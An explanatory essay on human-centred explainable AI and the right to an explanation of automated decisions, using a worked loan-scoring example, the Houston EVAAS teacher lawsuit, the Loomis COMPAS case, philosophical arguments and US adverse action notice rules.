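# Human-centred explainable AI and the right to an explanation of automated decisions

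## What an automated decision is, and what there is to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for making the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Human-centred explainable AI (HCXAI) is the branch of research that designs and judges explanations according to the needs, questions and circumstances of those who receive them. After the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, the claim spread widely that people have a right to an explanation when software refuses them a loan, screens out their job application or suspends them from work. Both XAI and HCXAI are relevant to this claim.

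An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation makes using software, with or without human involvement. For example, a lender's website may reject an applicant within seconds, or an insurer's staff may read a computed recommendation and nearly always follow it. European law has a narrower category, the solely automated decision, which involves no meaningful human contribution and falls under Article 22 of the GDPR. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system to decide, and the operator is the employee who works with the system's output.

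### From data to outcome

In most of these decisions, the decision-maker collects data about a person and enters the data into a model, a rule that turns items of information (features) into a number called the score. The decision-maker then compares the score with a threshold fixed beforehand. The result of the comparison either determines the outcome or goes to an operator as advice.

Take an invented lender with a very small model:

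score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years of credit history

Income and debt are in units of €10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores 6 or more. An applicant has an income of €30,000, a debt of €10,000 and one year of credit history. The score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, so the lender refuses the loan.

Even here, the parts have different origins. A statistician might have fitted the weights 2, −3 and 1 to the records of past borrowers. The threshold is a business choice about how many bad loans the lender will accept; if the lender raised it from 6 to 7, it would refuse more people, though nobody's score would change. The debt figure probably came from a credit bureau, which may have got it wrong. "Why did you refuse me?" therefore has several true answers. The debt lowered the score by three points, the lender requires six, the bureau reported a debt, and past borrowers with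 debts defaulted more often.

### Why a short sum is easy to follow

The applicant can check the lender's arithmetic by hand. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, name four mathematical properties that affect how easily a person can follow a model, and the loan formula is easy to follow on all four. It is linear, so another €10,000 of income adds 2 points whether the applicant earns €30,000 or €90,000. It is monotonic, meaning that more debt always lowers the score. It is continuous, so a small change in debt makes a small change in the score, although that can still change the decision, since 5.9 gets a refusal and 6 gets a loan. Its dimensionality, the number of features, is only three.

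Someone who has the formula can simulate the model, meaning they can work out in their head what it would return for any applicant. Selbst and Barocas take the term from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton and treat simulation as a minimum requirement for understanding. They admit that this notion is limited, because a person can simulate a rule perfectly without knowing why the rule is what it is.

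Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a small neural network that takes 100 features and has 50 intermediate units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of all 100 features and passes the result on only if it is positive. A final step computes a weighted sum of the 50 results. The network has 5,101 parameters, the numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit past cases. Every step is still simple arithmetic, and a person could do all ten thousand or so operations by hand. But the lender can no longer state a general rule such as "another €10,000 of debt lowers the score by three points". The effect of debt now depends on which units pass on a result, which in turn depends on the other 99 features, so the same extra debt might lower one applicant's score and raise another's.

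*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a user study of whether people could simulate a model and answer "what if" questions about it. Participants could do so with decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions, and somewhat less well with logistic regression, a weighted sum like the lender's that the model converts into a probability. They consistently failed with the largest neural networks. The paper suggests that people may begin to struggle at around 100 operations. The loan formula takes six, counting the comparison with the threshold. But no participant saw a tree or a regression with around 100 operations, so the results don't show whether people failed because of the number of operations or the structure of neural networks.

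Length alone seems to make an explanation harder to use, and even eight terms in a simple sum may be too many for a layperson. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess what a linear model would predict for the prices of New York apartments. Participants saw a version with either two or eight features, with the weights either visible or hidden. All versions made identical predictions. People who saw the two weights guessed best. In an unplanned analysis of their first two experiments, the researchers found that people who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights.

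### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

A decision subject may be unable to follow a decision because it is complex, because it is secret, or because understanding it takes expertise. The phrase "black box" obscures the last two reasons. If the lender kept its three-term formula secret, the applicant would know as little as if the model had a million parameters. Selbst and Barocas point out that many people do not even know that a company scores them. If the lender published the formula as computer code, only people who can read code could follow it. Neither problem is unique to machine learning, since a bank manager's private rule of thumb is also secret and a tax statute also needs an expert reader.

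The remedy depends on why a decision is hard to understand. Cofone's essay *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026) argues that people who lack the training to understand a system need an expert interpreter. If the system is too complex to explain fully, they should still be told whatever can be disclosed, such as the data used, how often the system errs and how its makers tested it. If the explanation is being kept secret, someone should examine whether the reason for withholding it is good.

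Organisations usually justify secrecy by saying that the model is a trade secret and that people who know the criteria will game the system, manipulating the criteria to get results they do not deserve. Cofone replies that gaming requires that people can change the feature, that the change takes little money or effort, and that it does not make them more deserving. The loan formula mostly does not meet these conditions. An applicant who pays off a debt to gain three points has become a safer borrower, and nobody can quickly build a long credit history. Hiding a debt would be gaming, but a lender can guard against that by checking the records. Selbst and Barocas are more cautious, holding that nobody can say in general whether machine learning makes a procedure easier or harder to game.

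Cofone's main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using the tool. According to a lawsuit, fewer than one patient in 500 appealed, and about nine in ten of the appealed refusals were reversed. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate can't be treated as the error rate for all refusals. Still, it would give a regulator reason to look further, and the company could have disclosed it without revealing any code. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on its internal AI review board.

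### What to explain, when, and to whom

If the lender is willing to explain, it could describe the system in general by giving the three features, their weights and the threshold of 6. It could account for this decision, in which income added six points, history added one, and debt subtracted three. It could justify the rule by showing why debt should count against people and why the threshold is set at 6. Or it could describe the human procedure around the model, such as who checks the data and whether an employee may overrule the score.

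Lawyers have argued most about the distinction between explaining a system in general and explaining a single decision. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) adds a second distinction, between explanations given before a decision and those given after it. Before a credit decision, the provider of a scoring system can tell people what kinds of data count, what the score is for and how lenders will use it, but not the reasons for a particular decision, which do not exist yet. Afterwards, the provider can also give the applicant's own score, the data behind it and the weights of those data. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) replies that the first distinction fails. A trained model generally returns the same output for the same inputs, so a complete account of the system,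 together with the applicant's data, already explains the decision.

Selbst and Powles are right about the loan formula, because anyone with the formula and the three figures can calculate the result of 4 before or after the application. Wachter and colleagues concede this for simple linear models that the provider fully discloses. The distinction matters when disclosure is partial. A lender that publishes its list of features but not their weights has described its system in some sense, but the applicant still can't tell what caused the rejection. Selbst and Powles think such a list hardly counts as an explanation. A complete account of the 5,101-parameter network would also let a reader work out the result in every case, but only with a computer.

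Justification is a separate matter, because a clear rule can rest on a pattern that nobody understands. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive. One example is the finding that employees who install a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stay longer in their jobs. An employer could state that rule in one line, and a rejected candidate would understand it but still want to know why the choice of browser matters. Sometimes a clear description is enough to expose a mistake. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma had gone to hospital sooner and received more intensive treatment. Doctors could see the error because they already knew about asthma. Selbst and Barocas remark that an expert would not have known what to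 think if the model had linked survival to skin cancer. For such cases, they propose that the decision-maker document how it built the model, including the alternatives it considered and dropped.

The procedure staff follow when using a model can matter more than the model itself. UnitedHealth called nH Predict a "care-support tool", which suggests that clinicians made the decisions. But the news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the tool's predictions, a target that inspecting the model would not have revealed.

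Different people need different accounts from among these. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) criticises most technical work for assuming a generic user, and sorts the real audiences by knowledge and aim. Developers know the technology and want to find faults. Operators such as doctors or bankers know their own field but have little technical training, and they need something they can act on quickly. Auditors and compliance officers check for fairness and legal compliance. Decision subjects tend to know least about the field or the technology, and they have the most at stake. Courts and lawyers need evidence. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) cites research on public defenders who struggled to build a case against forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance, partly because they could not understand how it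 had been developed.

The word "user" obscures these differences. In much of the research it means the operator, such as a loan officer, but elsewhere it means the applicant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited laypeople because they might use models or be affected by them, which are different positions. Mansi and colleagues at one point call both doctors and patients "users", although they argue that the two groups have different interests. Mansi and colleagues expect that explanations will usually suit the operator, because a company gains when its staff work well with a system and gains little by helping a patient or a tenant object. They infer this from incentives and reported cases, and did not survey the explanations that companies provide.

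### What an explanation is for

Some people simply want to understand what happened to them. Selbst and Barocas connect this wish with dignity, and with research showing that people accept an unwelcome outcome more readily when they were treated with respect during the procedure. But this wish gives little guidance on how much to explain, or what to give up for an explanation. Selbst and Powles therefore prefer to judge an explanation by what it enables the decision subject to do.

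An explanation may enable recourse, which means taking steps to get a better decision next time while accepting the present one as correct. The applicant scored 4, and another €10,000 of income would bring the score to 6. That is useful to know if the applicant can earn that much more. Selbst and Barocas object that such advice accepts the rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people subject to it.

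Contestation means challenging the decision as wrong and trying to have it reversed, which requires different information. Suppose the applicant paid off the €10,000 last year and the credit bureau never updated its file. The correct score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 7, so the lender should have approved the loan. To discover the error, the applicant needs to know which debt figure the lender used, and advice to earn more would not reveal that.

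In oversight, regulators, auditors and courts ask whether the system as a whole is accurate, lawful and fair. Explanations of individual decisions can't answer that. If the lender's formula refused creditworthy people from one district twice as often as those from another, each of them could receive a completely accurate explanation of their own score and still not see the pattern. Cofone proposes that regulators start with simple tables showing how many people in each group the system approved or refused, and then how its mistakes are distributed across those groups. Such tables would not help the applicant with the repaid debt, who needs to see a single line in their own file.

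## The Houston teachers' lawsuit and the moral case for an explanation

Teachers in Houston, Texas, could lose their jobs over a score they had no chance of checking for mistakes, unlike a loan applicant who can see the debt figure in a lender's file. In 2014 the Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and nine teachers sued the school district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas said it was a new question in his part of the federal court system whether a public employer may dismiss people based on a secret algorithm.

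### What the scores measured

From the 2011–12 school year, the district rated many of its teachers with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model estimated how much a teacher's students had improved on standardised tests and compared this with the state average for the same grade or course. The difference was divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to give an index. Teachers with an index of 2 or more were placed in the top of five categories, and those below −2 in the bottom one.

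A hypothetical teacher's students fall 3 points short of average growth. With a standard error of 1.5, the teacher's index is −2.0, just above the bottom category, but with a standard error of 1.4 it is about −2.1, which puts the teacher in that category. The teachers' expert testified that there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, but the two scores received different labels.

Student performance made up half of a teacher's overall appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30 per cent the year after. In 2012 the district added low value-added scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. The school board monitored progress towards this goal and judged principals by it. The share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3 to 25 per cent over three years, well short of the 85 per cent needed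 to meet the goal.

The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on the score alone, but Smith read the record differently. The union had identified twelve members whose contracts the district sought to end over low scores. Four of them had received letters citing lack of student progress, as shown by value-added scores, as the reason. All twelve resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings.

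### Why nobody in Houston could check them

The district gave teachers an overview of the method, instructions for reading their report, and a list of the students linked to them, with the share of each student's teaching they were responsible for. But SAS treated its formulas and code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores it bought. It conceded that no teacher would be able to recalculate a score. The teachers' expert tried and failed, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

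The formula alone would not have been enough, because each score depended on other people's. Suppose the invented lender dropped its threshold of 6 and approved only applicants who scored above the average of all applicants. Someone with the formula and their own file could still confirm their score of 4, but they would need everyone else's figures to confirm the refusal. EVAAS had this problem across a whole state, and Smith wrote of its "house-of-cards fragility". When teachers asked why the district would not recalculate a faulty score, the district answered that SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, and that this might change every other teacher's report.

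### What the judge decided

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Most of the Houston teachers had contracts that gave them a property interest in their jobs. The federal appeals court for the region had long held that a public school must tell a teacher the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. Texas law also gave teachers a hearing at which they could cross-examine witnesses. The dispute was about whether such a hearing is any use when the main evidence is a number that nobody present can check.

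Smith followed a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, in which the agency had dismissed two air traffic controllers after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them tested themselves. The appeals court overturned the dismissals for that reason, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had cross-examined its director. Smith thought the teachers' position was stronger in one respect, because a urine test detects a physical substance by an accepted procedure, whereas EVAAS was supposed to detect "effectiveness" by a recent method that, as the district admitted, academics still disputed.

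The district argued that the Constitution does not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but added that the company's trade secrets did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. If the secrecy is incompatible with due process, the district must give up the policy, but SAS can keep its secrets.

Smith called a score "accurate" only in the sense that SAS had calculated it correctly by its own formula, from the right data, on software that worked. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the formula measures good teaching. One of their own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution demands only a rational connection between a policy and its purpose, so governments may use imprecise methods. The teachers also lost their claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and denied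 them equal protection.

Smith also made no final ruling that the district had broken the law. The district had asked him for summary judgment, a decision in its favour without a trial, and in May 2017 he refused it only on the due process claim. The two sides settled that October, before a trial, as Education Week (2017) reported. The district had already stopped using EVAAS. According to a statement from the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended value-added dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the standard Smith had described.

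### The sentence in Wisconsin

A year before Smith's ruling, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had rejected a similar complaint in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten on three scales, and it rated Loomis high risk on all three. The sentencing judge mentioned this, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

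Northpointe, like SAS, kept its weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said Loomis could still check the information used to calculate his scores. His report listed 21 questions and their answers, including how many times police had arrested him before (twelve), and he could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

Loomis was like a loan applicant who sees the three figures in the file but not the weights 2, −3 and 1. That applicant can spot the debt repaid last year but can't discover that the software subtracted the debt twice. Smith worried about faults of this sort in Houston, from data-entry mistakes to glitches in the code. In Loomis's case, the secrecy also covered how COMPAS used gender. He argued that it counted gender itself as a risk factor, while the State argued that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. Nobody in the courtroom could say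 who was right, and the court upheld the use of the scores without finding out.

The court did attach conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report containing the scores must carry a written warning that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies have raised questions about whether they disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet validated them on Wisconsin's population, and that they were not developed for sentencing.

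Two justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about it. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack insisted that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get." She recalled that it had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, but had then turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief.

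The two rulings are formally compatible. Smith cited Loomis's case as one where the score did not determine the outcome, whereas Houston had made its score an official ground for dismissal. But the finding that COMPAS carried little or no weight depended heavily on the sentencing judge's later assurance that he would have passed the same sentence without it. Loomis could verify neither that assurance nor the score. The written warnings are addressed to judges and may make them more careful, but they do not help a defendant find an error.

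### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

The Fourteenth Amendment binds only public bodies, so it doesn't help an applicant turned down by a private lender. Even in Houston, it gave teachers only a chance to check whether their scores had been calculated correctly. It didn't require the district to justify dismissing people because of those scores. Whether decision-makers owe people more than this is a moral question.

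The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes the most developed argument for a moral right to an explanation. Her paper *The Right to Explanation* (2022) begins with a case similar to Houston's. Washington, D.C. had introduced a secret model for rating teachers, and a maths teacher named Sarah Bax asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do and sets three tests for a proposed right. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must do so better than the alternatives would. The burdens it imposes must also be tolerable, meaning that no one could reasonably reject the arrangement.

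The interest she has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, a cluster of abilities to present one's interests and values to those in charge and to further them within an institution. The abilities are influencing the rules, planning (which requires knowing what to do to get a result), and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. A Houston teacher would have wanted all three in order to argue about whether test growth should count for half the appraisal, know what to change in the classroom next year, and have a wrong score corrected.

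On her account, this interest becomes weighty enough to require protection only in institutions where some people make rules for others, knowledge of the rules is scattered, and people can't realistically stay out. Courts and welfare offices fit this description, and so do private institutions, such as employers and lenders, that hand out goods people need for a decent life. Such institutions are legitimate and fair only if people can adapt to their rules and correct their errors, just as punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to obey the law. Opacity takes these abilities away, whether it comes from an algorithm or a traditional bureaucracy. Her other opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities execute a man who never learns the charge.

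Vredenburgh then has to show that people need explanations, and not just evidence that something went wrong. Her example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. All the employers used personality tests. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Because he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, his father filed a discrimination complaint. The evidence was enough in this case because his father was a retired lawyer. Vredenburgh argues that most people would not know what the test was supposed to measure or whether it measured it well, so they would not know that they had grounds to complain. They need to be told why employers use the test.

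Decision-makers therefore owe people a *rule-based* explanation. For influence and accountability, people need the rule and the main reasons for it. For planning, they need the rule and reliable information about what generally brings about the outcome it rewards, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. Neither requires reconstructing how the system reached one person's result. Her example is an Australian scheme for detecting welfare overpayments, which treated annual income as if it had been earned evenly through the year, so seasonal workers received demands for money they did not owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without learning anything more about their own case.

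Tailoring a description to each person would burden decision-makers too heavily, and a detailed technical description would be useless to most recipients. Vredenburgh instead proposes a general description, with experts who help people use it free of charge, much as caseworkers do in welfare systems. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could phone to ask which document was missing.

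In Houston, this right would have given teachers more than Smith's ruling did in one respect, because the district would have had to defend its rule and explain why growth in test scores shows who teaches well. The Constitution did not require this. But the right would have given teachers less help in finding wrong scores. The general description the district already handed out was at least half of a rule-based explanation, and no one could find a wrong score with it. A free expert would not have helped, since the teachers' own expert could not reproduce the numbers. Publishing the rule exposed the Australian error because the error was in the rule, but publishing Houston's rule would not have shown whether SAS had linked a teacher to the wrong students.

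Vredenburgh also holds that, where the stakes are high and a decision imposes harm, the right to an explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply. She describes this right as one of a package that includes appeals. With these additions, her argument covers the Houston teachers, though an appeal would require access to the data as well as the rule.

### Respect, consent and the legitimacy of power

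Vredenburgh values explanations for what people can do with them. An older view is that people deserve reasons whether or not they can act on them. An employer that takes away someone's job without giving reasons treats that person as an item to sort rather than as someone who can weigh reasons and answer them. In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren list acknowledging human agency, alongside due process, among the functions of reason-giving in law. Smith similarly quoted the US Supreme Court, which said that due process should reduce mistakes and also convey to the individual "a feeling that the government has dealt with him fairly".

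This argument applies more easily than Vredenburgh's to a teacher whose low score was correct and who had no grounds for appeal. Its weakness is that very little explanation would satisfy it. Experiments can test whether explanations make people feel fairly treated, but a polite lie might have the same effect. Even if respecting people requires telling them the truth, "your students' results grew less than the state average" is true, and it would have told a Houston teacher almost nothing.

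In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge base a right to an explanation from businesses on trust and informed consent. They reject the view of consent as a single, finished transaction because it fits poorly when companies put data to secondary uses. Their argument suits the case of a lender that collected an applicant's data for one purpose and now uses it to score them. It fits Houston less well, since the teachers' complaint was about losing their jobs and had little to do with consent to the use of data.

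The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what makes power acceptable at all, rather than what the decision subject is owed. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. Lazar argues that power is justified only if it is used for good ends, in the right way, and by those with the right to hold it. Using it in the right way means staying within limits and following known rules that others can enforce. He thinks the right to hold power comes from the authorisation of the people ruled.

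He derives from this a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to find out whether power meets these conditions. He imagines a town that appoints a thousand litter wardens by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day the wardens are on the streets demanding that people pick up rubbish, but none can prove their authority. Lazar thinks they have none, because authority exists only if someone can verify it. If legitimate power requires publicity, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

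By this argument, the Houston system was objectionable even if every score was right. Voters elected a school board, the board adopted a policy, and the policy relied on scores from a company that would not show the board its method. Neither citizens nor the officials they elected could confirm that the district was treating like cases alike. In her complaint about the COMPAS hearing, Abrahamson described the same failure in a state's highest court.

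### Whether people explain themselves any better

Critics reply that this holds machines to a standard no human meets. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether demands for algorithmic transparency amount to a double standard. In the version of the objection that Lazar answers, we never really know why people decide as they do, and the reasons they give are often stories made up afterwards. A principal who rates a teacher poorly after watching a lesson may sincerely cite the lesson plan when the real cause was dislike. On this view, if power must be explained to be legitimate, human power is not legitimate either.

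Lazar thinks this is too pessimistic about human reasoning, but his main reply is that institutional explanations don't depend on access to anyone's mind. They cover the procedure someone followed, the evidence they used, the rationale they offered, and whether they treated similar cases alike. Vredenburgh never confined the right to algorithms, so she can accept the demand for equal treatment and apply the right to both human and algorithmic decisions.

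The reply works well for Houston. Under Texas law a teacher could cross-examine the principal, ask what happened in the lesson and call other witnesses, but could do nothing comparable with an EVAAS score. The reply works less well for Loomis, where the appeal depended partly on what the judge would have done without the score. That was a question about the judge's own thinking, and the higher court accepted his answer. The objection therefore shows that a human decision-maker doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation, but not that secret weights are acceptable.

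### Whether accuracy matters more

Most patients would choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain, and the same reasoning arguably applies to dismissals and criminal sentences. A more accurate system wrongs fewer people, and a complex model may also be fairer. Vredenburgh herself grants that complex but accurate algorithms can help to distribute benefits and burdens fairly, and that a blanket ban would sacrifice too much.

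Lazar objects that this argument would equally justify a wise and kindly dictator. He also argues that medicine is a special case, because researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. These conditions are often missing where institutions use algorithms to exercise power. They were missing in Houston, where there was no agreed measure of good teaching to test EVAAS against and the district had set a target for getting rid of people.

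It is also doubtful that secrecy or complexity often makes a system more accurate. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model with four items (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted as well as COMPAS. Even if a system were accurate on average, and right about 95 teachers in 100, the other five would still need a way to show that their results were wrong. The objection is still strong where independent tests have shown a large gain in accuracy and an explanation would sacrifice it, but neither Houston nor Wisconsin had shown that this was the case.

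### Whether other protections would do

The most direct objection challenges Vredenburgh's second test, that nothing else protects the interest as well. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) consider a right to an explanation of a specific decision, a right to an explanation of a whole system, and a right derived from the idea that citizens owe each other publicly acceptable reasons. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

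The Houston ruling supports them more than one might expect. The air traffic controllers needed a urine sample they could test, and didn't need the chemistry explained. Smith likewise found that the teachers lacked the means to test their scores. A trustworthy outside body with full access to SAS's data and code might have provided this without explaining anything to anyone. An independent audit could also have compared scores across groups of teachers. Education Week noted that the method put teachers of English learners and of high-achieving students at risk of lower scores.

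Vredenburgh answers with the Behm case. Audits and complaint procedures depend on someone suspecting a problem, and people who have been given no reasons seldom know what to suspect. An audit may also approve a system but miss the one teacher whose students SAS mixed up with a colleague's. People can't tell in advance whether theirs is one of the rare cases. Much the same is true of cross-examination, which may change few verdicts but is available to every defendant. This reply adequately supports a right to the data and grounds of one's own case when the stakes are high. It gives weaker support to a right to have the whole system explained to each person, because an auditor can often do more with that information than the person can.

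### An individual right or public oversight

Suppose SAS had shown its code and data in confidence to an inspector appointed by the school board, and the inspector had published the rule, the error rate and the results for different groups of teachers. That would largely satisfy Lazar. He holds that duties of explanation are owed primarily to the political community, that explaining the system can serve as well as explaining each decision, and that informing the public's representatives can be enough where openness would encourage people to game the system. He does consider it part of legitimate power that people facing an adverse decision can see the evidence and defend themselves. But his main argument is for oversight, and a teacher with a miscalculated score could still lose her job under a system that passed inspection.

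In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk goes further in the same direction. She argues that technical disclosure mostly empowers the experts who can read it, many of them from private companies, and creates intermediaries who answer to nobody. Vredenburgh's free experts would have to avoid becoming such a group. Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole to the public, in plain terms and by standards the public has set through politics. In Houston, this would have forced a debate about whether growth in students' test scores should decide teachers' careers, but no individual teacher could have claimed it as a remedy.

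Vredenburgh's argument and the argument from respect do support an individual's claim to an explanation, and Vredenburgh's also indicates when that claim is strong. She thinks refusing a loan is serious enough to call for an explanation every time, whereas one employer's rejection of one application may call for one only when evidence of discrimination appears. This matters for the applicant with a score of 4 because Lazar's argument is weaker in that case. He distinguishes bodies that govern in the public's name or on its behalf from companies that only operate with its permission, and he allows that standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to such companies. An ordinary private lender is one of them, so the applicant's moral claim has to rest mainly on how badly people need credit and how little they can do about a refusal they do not understand.

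## The reasons an American lender must give for refusing credit

Private lenders in the United States must give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and lenders call the letter that gives the reasons an adverse action notice. The duty is forty years older than the GDPR, and it applies whether a formula or a loan officer made the decision.

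### Why Congress wanted reasons, and who gets them

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. A Senate report of 1976 called the duty to give reasons "a strong and necessary adjunct" to that ban. Courts later explained that a lender is less likely to discriminate if it knows it will have to explain a refusal. The senators also expected the notices to educate people. A refused applicant could work on their credit standing (recourse) or, if the lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information, have the mistake corrected (contestation). Congress wanted one short letter to serve both purposes, and also expected the letters to improve competition between lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency mainly responsible for consumer finance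 law, brings these aims together in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022).

A lender must give reasons for "adverse action", which includes refusing a new loan, closing someone's account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. It may also have to give reasons after an informal enquiry, if it looked at the person's information and told them it would not lend. People who withdraw their application get no notice. The rules for businesses are somewhat different and depend on their revenue.

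The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant after it has all the information it normally considers. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the lender can either state the reasons in the notice or tell applicants that they may ask for them. An applicant who gets the second kind of notice and doesn't write back isn't told the reasons.

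### What counts as a specific reason

Under Regulation B, a lender may not merely tell applicants that they failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. If the invented lender from the first section operated in the United States, it could not send a letter that read only "You scored 4 and we require 6".

The official commentary to the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

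However, a lender need only name the factor, not say how or why it counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful letter to the applicant who scored 4 could consist of the words "length of credit history" and "debt", with no figures, weights, threshold or defence of the rule.

The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If the lender's software passes an applicant but an employee refuses them after reading the file, the letter must give the employee's reasons, even if the software had already scored the same items. If a middling score sends the file to an employee, who then refuses the applicant, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers refusal automatically, the lender must disclose that fact.

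### One refusal, two lawful reasons

Income and credit history both added points to the applicant's score, so the lender can call either one a reason for refusal only by comparing the applicant with other people. Whether either one counts as a reason then depends on which people the lender chooses.

The CFPB accepts two comparisons in its commentary. The lender may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark.

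Suppose that all the lender's applicants have on average an income of €35,000, a debt of €5,000 and four years of credit history, and that those who just pass have an income of €40,000, a debt of €10,000 and one year of history. The formula (2 × income − 3 × debt + years of history, with money in units of €10,000) gives these points:

| Factor | This applicant | All applicants | Shortfall | Applicants who just pass | Shortfall |
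| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Debt | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 0 |
| Credit history | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 2 |

If the lender compares the applicant with the typical person who applies, the main reason for refusal is a short credit history, followed by debt and then income. Income is the only reason if the comparison is with people who barely qualified for a loan. A letter based on either comparison would be accurate and lawful. The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results to either of these, and it does not require the lender to tell the applicant which method it used.

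The choice affects what the applicant does next. An applicant may wait after reading "length of credit history", or look for better-paid work after reading "income". Two more years of history or another €10,000 a year would each raise the score to 6. Paying off about €6,700 of the debt would also be enough, and is probably the quickest way for an applicant with savings, but the first letter lists debt second and the other leaves it out.

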